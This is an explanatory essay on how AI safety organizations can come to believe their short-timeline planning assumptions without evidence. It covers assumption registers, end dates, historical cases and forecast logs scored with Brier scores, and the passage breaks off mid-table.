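# Safeguards against scenario capture in AI safety organizations

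## When a planning assumption turns into a belief

AI safety organizations are the research groups, policy institutes and funders that try to make the arrival of advanced AI less dangerous. They have to plan without knowing when it will arrive. People in the field call estimates of the date "AI timelines". These estimates are usually for transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change civilization, for instance by doubling the pace of scientific progress, or by taking over from humanity if their goals were wrong. Timelines range from short (a few years) to long (decades).

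An organization can sensibly plan around a short timeline while thinking it improbable, just as a hospital rehearses for a mass-casualty event that its managers do not expect this year. But something has gone wrong if, after some years of rehearsal, the managers do expect the event and nothing they have learned explains why. Scenario capture, which is not an established term, is shorthand for coming to believe a planning assumption without evidence that would justify the change.

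### A 15% scenario with 47% of the effort

A hypothetical organization with 30 staff plans around a scenario in which transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029. This is its planning scenario, the described future against which it tests or designs its plans. Its working assumption is that AI arrives by the end of 2029. A working assumption is a claim an organization plans on for a stated purpose, whether or not its staff think it probable. Here the staff's credence in the claim, the probability they give it on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 0.15.

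They plan on the scenario anyway because of leverage, which is how much good a unit of work does if a given scenario is true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the word similarly, for expected impact given a timeline, and treats it separately from the timeline's probability. The paper disputes that the shortest timelines always have the most leverage. Suppose the staff judge that their work does five times as much good if AI comes by 2029 as otherwise, because few other people would have had time to help.

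A scenario's decision weight is its share of effort, found by multiplying credence by leverage and dividing by the total over all scenarios:

decision weight = (credence × leverage) ÷ (sum of credence × leverage over all scenarios)

The short-timeline scenario scores 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and everything else scores 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The short-timeline scenario's decision weight is then 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.85), or 47%, which comes to 14 of the 30 staff.

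Splitting effort in proportion is exactly right if each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same amount of good, so that returns diminish steadily. If returns did not diminish at all, the organization should put all 30 people on the longer timelines, since 0.85 is greater than 0.75. The split also depends heavily on the leverage figure, which is a judgement. With a leverage of 3, 35% of effort goes to the shorter timelines, and with a leverage of 10, 64% does.

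An organization can rationally have nearly half its staff working on a scenario they think has about a one-in-seven chance of happening, so a large share of effort doesn't by itself prove scenario capture.

Real calculations look much like the invented one. In a post on Multiplier, Trevor Levin considered whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. He started from when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may not be when AI reaches a particular level of ability. He used rough figures that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had endorsed in conversation: 15% of the "decision importance" falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% after that. Levin then tripled the pre-2029 share for leverage and cut the post-2036 share to a third. After rescaling to 100%, the 15% had become about 44% and the 40% had become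 13%. The degree was worth taking before this weighting but not after it.

Levin acknowledges that his multipliers, which he adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, may be "totally wrong". He shows every step, so a reader can remove the leverage weighting. But he also proposes that people treat the weighted distribution as the "key timeline", which carries some risk because most listeners take a timeline to be a forecast. Someone who hears "44% before 2029" without seeing the calculation will probably mistake it for a probability.

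### What would count as capture

Suppose that a year later the staff of the invented organization report a credence of 0.47. They may have good reason. The rise from 0.15 to 0.47 multiplies the odds by about five, from 15:85 to 47:53. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, that requires evidence about five times as probable if the scenario is true as if it is false.

Five is also the leverage, and this is not a coincidence. With two scenarios, multiplying the odds by the leverage gives the decision weight, in the same way that multiplying them by the strength of the evidence gives the new credence. Staff who report their decision weight as their credence have treated a scenario's importance as if it were evidence for that scenario.

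The mistake also compounds. If managers take 0.47 as the new credence and apply the leverage of five again, the scenario gets 82% of effort, or 24 to 25 people. One more round brings it to 96%. The organization can thus move almost all of its effort onto a scenario that began with a credence of 15% without anyone having to argue for the move.

The most direct sign of capture is upward drift in credence, where drift means a change in reported credence that the recorded evidence does not explain. An observer can infer little from the level alone, because a newly founded organization might start at 0.47 for sound reasons. Detecting drift requires an earlier figure and some record of what happened in between, and many organizations will have neither.

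Two weaker signs are plans with no end condition and forecasts that nobody checks. If nobody can name a date or an event that would end the short-timeline programme, staff are treating the scenario as settled in practice, whatever probability they would give when asked. A team that predicted particular capabilities for last spring and never checked whether they arrived has skipped the only available test of its view of the future. An organization with both faults could still hold accurate beliefs, but its managers and funders would have no way to know.

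### Hedging and betting

Something like this may have happened across the field. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, raised a closely related worry in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay in Forethought's newsletter that Ord also posted to the Effective Altruism Forum that March.

His main claim is that beliefs about timelines should take the form of a probability distribution spread over a wide range of dates, because well-informed people have disagreed for years and nobody has the evidence to settle the matter. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He points out that even people with a reputation for short timelines hold broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2028 as the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.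 Yet he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% interval ends after 2050.

For Ord, hedging against early AI means giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for them. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more of it. He says the people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly, and that there is "even a risk" that they have gone further and are "actively betting" on AI coming early. He is tentative about this: "I'm not sure, as it is hard to know the full portfolio of work." His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones.

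The invented organization illustrates the difference between hedging against a scenario and betting on it. With a credence of 0.15 and a leverage of five, devoting 47% of its effort to the scenario is a hedge. Devoting 82% would require a leverage of 25 to justify, and an organization that did so without having estimated leverage that high would be betting.

A bet on short timelines means giving up projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord's example is a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He grants that work done now has an extra advantage because safety is more neglected today than it will be later. Even so, he guesses that someone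 whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time.

Ord sounded surer about part of this in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He described some colleagues and friends as overconfident about short timelines, though he thought governments were making a bigger mistake in the opposite direction. He also thought people should specialize, so that somebody covers each plausible timeframe but no individual has to cover them all. If he is right, an organization could put all 30 of its people on the 2029 scenario without holding a mistaken belief, provided that others were working on the remaining scenarios and its own staff still gave the 2029 scenario a 15% chance.

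In the forum discussion of the essay, Greenblatt accepted that distributions should be broad but argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He sees more leverage there because short timelines are more neglected and riskier, and because it is easier to aim work at a world that still resembles the present one. He adds that planning for something close keeps people in "near mode", a concrete and practical way of thinking, which he expects to help mostly by guarding against cognitive biases. He also expects work designed for short timelines to carry over fairly well if AI comes late, and work designed for long timelines to carry over less well if it comes early. On this view, mistakenly focusing on the near term would do little harm.

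Greenblatt's case also rests on his credence in short timelines. He gives about 25% to the full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Ord's one in five for the same five years refers to a more demanding event, so the figures are not directly comparable. Taken at face value, and with a leverage of three for both men, Ord's credence implies devoting 43% of effort to the five-year scenario, and Greenblatt's implies 75%. Much of their disagreement about focus may therefore come from their different probabilities, and an organization that adopts Greenblatt's allocation while claiming Ord's credence would need to explain why.

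Neither Ord nor Levin can say what the field as a whole believes or how it divides its labour. Levin is not sure that the field's allocation is far from his leverage-weighted figures. Ord's worry is reasonable but so far untested. Both men are relying on impressions, since nobody in the exchange offers a count of people or money by timeline.

### Why AI safety organizations are exposed

Feedback on the central question is very slow. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow, but Ord thinks uncertainty about transformative AI is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us. Plenty of news about AI arrives sooner, but it bears on the question only indirectly. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord uses the example of METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. He says that even if METR's trend continued perfectly, nobody knows what length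 of task would correspond to human-level AI.

Uneventful years are some evidence against short timelines. If the invented organization spreads its 15% credence evenly over the three years to the end of 2029, and the first year passes without transformative AI or other relevant news, its credence should fall to 10.5% (0.10 divided by 0.95). But this holds only if the end date stays fixed. If the staff plan each January for AI "within three years", the window moves forward every year, and an uneventful year never counts as evidence against the assumption.

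Hiring and funding can also raise an organization's confidence in its planning scenario. A person who expects transformative AI in fifty years is unlikely to apply to an organization that plans for 2029, and a funder who expects the same is unlikely to pay for it. If ten of the 30 staff leave and are replaced by ten people who each give the scenario a 50% chance, the average credence rises from 15% to 27% although nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers may be right, but the new average is evidence about recruitment, and a manager could easily mistake it for evidence about AI.

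Agreement can also spread when people defer to one another. Levin says that he basically defers to Greenblatt on when AI will reach given capabilities. Greenblatt usually gives a figure close to the one he would hold without deferring to anyone, so that people do not end up deferring in circles. If ten members of staff take their number from him, their ten matching survey answers will reflect roughly one person's judgement. Comparing their answers with those of an outside panel helps somewhat. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed in April and May 2026, includes economists, policy researchers and high-performing forecasters as well as AI scientists and industry leaders.

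People in the field have good reason to discuss a scenario in proportion to how much it matters, meaning its credence multiplied by its leverage. A new staff member who judges probability by how often a scenario comes up in meetings will therefore arrive at an estimate near the decision weight of 47%, even though no one has misled them. Ord suspects that much of the dispute about timelines arises this way, with some people stressing what would be momentous if true and others stressing what is most likely. A similar misreading of *AI 2027* occurred in public. By the time it was being written, Ord says, 2027 had become an illustrative early date for Kokotajlo, but many media outlets still reported it as a sharp prediction.

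Working on a scenario every day may make it feel more probable, since people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The near mode that Greenblatt values could have this drawback as well as the benefits he expects.

Organizations can use several practices against scenario capture, each meant to detect a different sign of it. An assumption register, a dated list of working assumptions with their reasons and end dates, is meant to catch plans that no longer have an end point. A forecast log lets staff check whether the people who are confident about the scenario have been right about nearer events. Asking the same people at set intervals how likely they think the scenario is should reveal any rise in their confidence, and comparing that rise with the recorded evidence helps to separate drift from learning. A red team, a group assigned to argue against the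 main view or develop a neglected scenario, looks for arguments that nobody on the staff otherwise has a reason to make. Changing the planning scenario on a schedule reveals plans that work in only one future.

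## Recording working assumptions and giving them an end date

For each claim in an assumption register, staff record their credence in it, the reason for acting on it, the decisions that depend on it, the signposts to watch, an owner and an end date. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would be evidence for or against the assumption. A shared spreadsheet is enough. Someone who joins two years later can then see that colleagues chose to plan on a claim, and how probable they thought it was at the time.

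### One complete entry

In January 2027 the invented organization might record its short-timeline assumption like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Transformative AI arrives by 31 December 2029. |
| Credence | 0.15, the average of separate estimates by all 30 staff in January 2027. |
| Reason for acting on it | Our work does about five times as much good if the claim is true, because few other people would have had time to help. This gives a decision weight of 47%. |
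| Decisions that depend on it | 14 of 30 staff work on this scenario. Their projects must produce results by the end of 2028. We have postponed a four-year training fellowship. |
| Signposts | More likely if true: by 31 December 2027, outside evaluators confirm that an AI system has completed, without human correction, a research project that would take a skilled team three months. More likely if false: on that date, the best system that outside evaluators have tested still fails most projects that would take one skilled person a month. |
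| Owner | The deputy director, who does not run the short-timeline programme. |
| End date | 31 December 2027. The assumption then lapses unless the director renews it in writing, with a new credence and a new end date. After a lapse, no new project may rely on it, and existing projects need a fresh justification within three months. |

Staff will find it hardest to separate the credence in a claim from the reason for planning on it. An employee who gives the reason as "AI progress has been very fast" has explained why the claim might be true, which affects the credence. The reason for planning on the claim is leverage, which would still justify a good deal of work if the credence fell to 0.10.

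The list of dependent decisions shows managers what they would have to change if the assumption failed. If no decision depends on a claim, it can be removed from the register. The owner should be someone whose job does not depend on whether the assumption holds. If the head of the short-timeline programme owned the assumption that timelines are short, they would be deciding each year whether their own programme was still needed.

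Staff can also work out beforehand how the entry should change if a year passes without the scenario occurring. If their 15% is spread evenly over the three years, the credence drops to 10.5% after the first. With leverage still at five, the decision weight falls from 47% to 37%, so about 11 people should work on the scenario in 2028 instead of 14. New evidence could justify a different number, but anyone who wants to keep all 14 has to say what that evidence is.

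### Finding the assumptions worth recording

Assumptions that people have stopped noticing are harder to list than the 2029 date, which nobody in the organization is likely to overlook. RAND, an American research institute, developed a procedure for finding them. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how the procedure grew out of work for the US Army, whose planners had been trying to look 30 years ahead by extending current trends. It tests an existing plan in five steps.

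The first step is to identify the plan's important assumptions. An assumption here is any assertion about the future that underlies what an organization does or plans to do, however certain it seems. It is important if its failure would force the organization to change its plans significantly. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions "load-bearing". The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would have stayed the same without them, so the assumption that it would have allies was not important. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important because its whole concept of operations relied on them.

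Few organizations write such assumptions down, so planners have to work backwards from a choice in the plan and ask what the world would have to be like for that choice to be right. Dewar and colleagues did this with a draft of new Army doctrine and agreed with its writers on 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight unstated. They print nine of the 23 as examples, and of those nine they thought only the unstated ones were arguably important.

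The invented organization would find other assumptions besides the date if it did the same exercise. Its staff plan to finish their projects by the end of 2028, which makes sense only if companies and governments will still take outside advice then. If they stop listening in 2027, all 14 people could be right about the date of AI and still achieve nothing. The number of people the scenario merits also depends on the leverage figure, and is about ten if the true figure is three. Both assumptions deserve their own entries.

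The second step is to find which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period would make them false. Planners should consider what could happen rather than predict what will. In an exercise for the Army, 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, imagined waking after 30 years asleep and being asked to advise on the Army's role. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, and the questions showed what they thought might have changed. Dewar and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders at this stage. They also warn against dismissing possibilities as improbable, since planners might once have dismissed the disappearance of the threat in Europe for that reason.

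Third, planners choose signposts for the vulnerable assumptions. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, and ambiguity tends to be the bigger problem. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this was happening, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt. Planners therefore have to judge what mix of supporting and opposing events would be enough. Fakery is also a problem for AI safety organizations because much of the news about AI comes from companies with products to sell, so the example entry relies on outside evaluators.

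The last two steps are to plan shaping actions, which are meant to make an assumption come true or fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's book, taking an unreliable car to the garage before a dinner date is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend another car is a hedging action. The invented organization could shape its assumption about being heard in 2028 by getting to know officials now. It could hedge by having some of the 14 do work that would still be useful in 2035. Toby Ord uses "hedging" differently, to mean preparing for AI to come early, while here the organization prepares for its early date to be wrong.

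Assumption-Based Planning sets a planning horizon but no end date for each assumption. Once planners have listed an important assumption, it stays on the list for the next cycle unless events overtake it. That suits an army that wants to find every weak point in its plans. An organization worried about its own beliefs needs more because, as Dewar's book explains, the assumptions behind a successful plan can become part of an organization's procedures and culture until nobody can challenge them, because everybody accepts them.

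### Checking the premises behind a belief

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) teaches it as one of the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for exposing and testing reasoning. An online summary, *Key Assumptions Check*, sets out four steps. Analysts write down their current view where everyone can see it. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the view to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises the view needs and consider what information would overturn them. The summary recommends the check at the start of a project and when a group has worked on an issue long enough to have formed a strong mindset.

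*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper that relied largely on a check of assumptions. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps in the information, considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been correct but no longer was. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, recorded dissenting views and rated how much the conclusion depended on it.

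Unlike Assumption-Based Planning, which tests a plan, a key assumptions check tests a belief. If analysts applied the check to "AI arrives by the end of 2029" and asked why it must be true, the staff could answer that it needn't be and probably isn't. They would learn more by checking the premises behind the 0.15 probability and the fivefold leverage. Someone may have reached 0.15 by assuming that spending on computing power keeps growing until 2029, and that premise can turn out to be false on its own.

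*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains something close to a list of working assumptions. It lists five behind their research on AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The first is that developers will keep using roughly today's methods, for which the paper cites trends in computing power and data. The second is that AI will not stop improving at the human level, for which it cites systems that already outperform people at particular tasks. The third is that the date of powerful AI is very uncertain, and the fourth is that AI might speed up its own development. The fifth is that ability will grow without large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Because powerful AI might come soon, the researchers favour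 safety measures that engineers could add quickly to current systems.

A register would add a probability, an owner and an end date to each of these. The probability matters because Shah and colleagues call it "plausible" that powerful AI arrives by 2030, and readers interpret such words very differently. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes an example from 1951, when an official estimate had called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board responsible for such estimates what they took the phrase to mean, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. It would also help to list signposts, meaning events that would count against an assumption. For the assumption of gradual progress, one would be a large gain in ability without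 a matching rise in computing power or research effort, and the team could decide now how large a gain would make it change its plans.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a great war during the next ten years. This was a reasonable working assumption because Germany had just lost a war, the government needed to save money, and the assumption had an implied end date in 1929.

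In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded his colleagues to remove that end date. From then on, the armed services were to assume on any given day that there would be no major war for the next ten years. Ministers arranged to review the assumption every year, but it stood unless somebody persuaded them to drop it. The cabinet dropped it in March 1932, six months after Japan invaded Manchuria, when the heads of the armed services pressed for its end.

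Historians disagree about how much harm the rule did. The traditional view is that it gave the Treasury a standing reason to refuse money and left Britain's forces and arms industry badly run down by the early 1930s. John Ferris has argued that it had little influence on the services' policies in the first half of the 1920s. Much of the fall in spending came soon after 1919, when any government would have been demobilizing. Rearmament was also slow after the rule ended, because the Depression and public support for disarmament kept spending down. Britain might therefore have had much the same forces in 1932 without the rule.

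The change of 1928 is instructive even if Ferris is right. The original wording would have required ministers in 1929 to decide afresh whether to expect ten years of peace, but the new wording let them keep the assumption by doing nothing. An organization that plans each January for AI "within three years" can do the same, although it assumes the dangerous event is near instead of far away. An annual review helps, but a committee can get through one by agreeing that nothing much has changed. The example entry therefore has a calendar date on which the assumption lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it.

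### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

An end date does not help much if people read every event as support for what they already assume. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The official commission that investigated the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", as quoted in RAND's *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), by Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard. The Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the main judgements in the prewar estimate were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence reports. Poor sources were also to blame, so the analysts' assumptions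 only partly explain the failure.

The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden weapons work from inspectors in the early 1990s. But because of that history, they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The commission found that they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no weapons programmes. Contrary evidence can carry little weight under such a standard. Department of Energy specialists said that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were poorly suited to enriching uranium, but most agencies kept treating the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme.

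Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 90% sure a country has hidden weapons, and expects a search to find nothing 60% of the time if the weapons exist and 100% of the time if they don't. One empty search should lower the analyst's credence only to 84%, so it feels natural to explain it away. But five empty searches should lower it to 41% if the searches are independent, while an analyst who explains away each one separately will still be at 90%.

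Staff at an AI safety organization could explain away a slow year in the same way, by supposing that companies were keeping their best systems secret. That may sometimes be true. Writing signposts in January makes this harder, because the staff have already said what a slow year would look like and whether it would count for or against their assumptions. They can score the signposts in a forecast log.

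### How good the evidence is

The Iraq failure did much to spread structured techniques. A 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use them, but when Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one in three said they never did. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had been trained in them or thought them valuable. Time pressure made no detectable difference. Artner and colleagues, by contrast, heard in almost all their unclassified interviews that many analysts thought the techniques took too long. Both findings could be right if users and non-users alike complain about lack of time, but Coulthart's survey could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

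Artner and colleagues also looked at what the agencies produced. Their pilot review covered 63 documents, of which 18 made visible use of at least one technique:

| Documents | Number | Visible use of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

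The documents that used techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. This support is weaker than it sounds because scenarios were the most common technique in the sample, and a paper with several scenarios will almost by definition discuss several outcomes. Artner and colleagues judged the documents' quality themselves and did not test whether any were accurate. They present the review as a demonstration of method, with a sample too small to draw conclusions about the agencies in general.

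The reviewers found that many National Intelligence Council papers listed their key assumptions near the beginning and then offered no alternative to them. Another paper from the council rested on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought open to challenge, and they wanted to see the evidence against it and the consequences if it was wrong. Writers can list an assumption and still treat it as certain, so a register that has only a column of claims may achieve very little.

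The earlier experiments that Artner and colleagues summarize gave mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial and had little effect in the other. A 2004 experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people judge how well each piece of evidence fits each of several explanations. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate, which is a concern for any organization that works within one scenario.

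Coulthart's review is more favourable, finding moderate to strong evidence for three of the 12 core techniques he examined: analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The key assumptions check was not among them. He also found that groups were less creative when they worked face to face, which suggests that staff should list assumptions alone before meeting to discuss them.

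Mandel and Tetlock criticize structured techniques as a whole, arguing that they spread because influential people in powerful agencies endorsed them, without evidence that they work. They also object that training warns analysts only about overconfidence, although some studies have found intelligence forecasts to be underconfident. Their third objection is that the techniques leave many choices to the user, so two analysts can follow the same steps and get different answers. In one experiment they cite, analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses gave less coherent probabilities than untrained colleagues, in that their figures for the parts of a possibility did not add up to their figure for the whole.

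Both objections apply to registers. If managers keep warning staff about scenario capture, they may learn to report low credences whatever the evidence, which is as much a mistake as reporting high ones. If only one person fills in the credence, the figure will reflect that person's quirks. Mandel and Tetlock recommend averaging several people's estimates, as in the example entry, because this cancels out some of the error.

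Defenders reply that the experiments are a poor guide to real work because they have mostly tested individuals, whereas agencies use the techniques in groups, partly to bring disagreements into the open. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard handbook on the subject, answer Tetlock's result by saying that agencies use scenarios to lay out possible futures, not to predict. Heuer, who developed the competing-hypotheses method, also thought common sense was enough to show its value. In a 2010 exchange that Mandel and Tetlock quote, he wrote that he "would be inclined to ignore" a test that did not replicate the way agencies use the method. The point about groups is fair, but if the agencies' own conditions are the ones that matter, the agencies should test the techniques under those conditions. When Artner and colleagues interviewed agency staff in 2014, no agency was routinely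 measuring the techniques' effect on quality.

Assumption-Based Planning has even less independent evidence behind it. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar later described a manufacturer whose plans assumed continued economic growth. His team pointed out this assumption in late 2000, shortly before the market fell, and the company was less surprised than it might have been. The example is encouraging, but it comes from the method's inventor, and nobody can know what the company would have done without him.

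Heuer's appeal to common sense is more convincing for a register than for the technique he was defending. No experiment is needed to show that people can't tell whether a credence has risen unless they know what it was before. But none of these studies tested whether writing down an assumption makes people less likely to come to believe it. Because the benefit is uncertain, the invented organization should keep its register short, perhaps five or six load-bearing assumptions. It should also teach people how to use the register, since training was the factor most strongly linked to use in Coulthart's survey.

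## Keeping a forecast log that can count against the scenario

A forecast log is a dated record of probability forecasts that people later mark true or false and score. Staff who have written signposts into an assumption register can use them as their first questions. But staff can compile a long record of accurate forecasts without testing their planning scenario, because much of what is easy to predict about AI would happen whether or not the scenario is true.

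### Choosing questions whose answers differ between scenarios

For each question, staff should write down beforehand how probable the event is if the planning scenario is true and how probable it is if the scenario is false. The invented organization might enter these estimates in January 2027, for events due by the end of that year:

| Event | Probability if AI arrives by 2029 | Probability if it does not | Forecast at a credence of 0.15 |
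|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators confirm that an AI system has completed a three-month team research project without human correction | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| The best system that outside evaluators have tested still fails most one-month projects | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Some company's new model beats the current record on a well-known AI test | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the credence. For the three-month project it is 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.175.

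The question about a new record does not test the scenario, because a new record is equally likely whether the scenario is true or false. If the record falls, the weights for and against the scenario are 0.15 × 0.95 and 0.85 × 0.95. The 0.95 cancels, so the credence stays at 0.15. If the record stands, 0.05 cancels in the same way. A team could answer fifty such questions, get nearly all of them right and feel that events had confirmed its view of AI, although someone who expects transformative AI in 2060 would have scored just as well. The three-month project does test the scenario, because it is six times as probable if the scenario is true as if it is false. Its absence would be evidence against the scenario, since staff expect that 40% of the time if the scenario is true and 90% of the time if it is false.

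Writing down both probabilities also makes it possible to check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. A forecaster might report a credence of 0.15 and accept the 0.60 and the 0.10, but put the chance of the three-month project at one in three. That forecast fits a credence of 0.47, which is the scenario's decision weight. The forecaster may only have been careless, but a manager who saw the same gap on several questions would have reason to ask which figure they believe.

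Questions can look relevant without helping to distinguish between the scenarios. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast a year of developments in AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People with such short timelines tended to forecast higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Yet they did about as well overall as people with longer timelines, whose lead could be due to chance.

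People can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace human workers. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. A benchmark question would do little to settle their dispute. Questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory may do better, but they also need to be chosen carefully. A group in which short timelines were common underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The group's median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

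The survey also had wording problems that a small organization could easily repeat. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question had no answer. The revenue question quoted a starting figure that was months out of date. Some respondents gave low forecasts for a cybersecurity benchmark because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, so their answers mixed views about ability and disclosure. Each log entry should therefore name the source that will be used to settle it and a person who will settle it if that source disappears.

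### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual way to score a log is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over N forecasts, where p is the probability given to each event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

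Exaggerating a forecast makes its score worse on average. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% instead, they can expect 0.25, the same as if they had said 50%.

The score depends on how hard the questions were as well as on how good the forecaster was. To pull these apart, the scorer puts similar forecasts into groups, such as all those between 60% and 70%, and works out how often the events in each group happened. The score then splits into three parts:

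Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's forecast probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b, the frequency for the whole log. It is high when forecasters separate the events that will happen from those that won't. Outcome uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions and peaks at 0.25 when half of the events happen.

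Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, kept one of the few logs of this kind with published scores. Javier Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of workshop slides, gives the split:

0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between forecast and frequency, so Open Philanthropy's staff were quite good at judging how uncertain they were. Their resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, or about 15% of the maximum, which means they did not know very much about which events would happen. About half of the events in the log did happen, so a colleague who wrote 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without giving any information about which events were more likely.

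Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organization's internal guide to forecasting, suspects that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that they need to do research to achieve good resolution. If he is right, an organization that wants its forecasts to distinguish between possible futures will have to spend longer on fewer questions.

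The Brier score can miss scenario capture for two reasons. Squaring the errors removes their direction, and good forecasts on one subject can offset bad ones on another. A team could forecast its own hiring and publications very well while leaning towards its planning scenario on every question about AI. The team can check for this by taking the events that are more probable if the scenario is true and comparing the number it forecast with the number that happened. If ten such events had an average forecast of 60%, staff expected six to happen. If only three did, the forecasts leaned towards the scenario, though ten events are too few to rule out bad luck.

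### Open Philanthropy's log

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the start of the practice to early 2016. The aim was to state the predictions implicit in grant decisions so that staff could later check their accuracy. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the main account of the results, describes the routine. Each grant write-up had an optional table in which the investigator completed the sentence "With X% confidence, I predict that…" and gave a date. After the grant was approved, the forecasts went into a database. Investigators marked them true, false or not assessed when the grant came up for renewal or, if it did not, when the forecasts fell due. Each investigator could then see a chart of their own calibration.

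By 16 March 2022 the log held 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of those as true or false, were late in scoring 487, and had given up on 115, for instance because the wording was too vague or the grant never went ahead. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false.

Open Philanthropy published the counts behind its calibration chart:

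| Forecast | Number scored | Number that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
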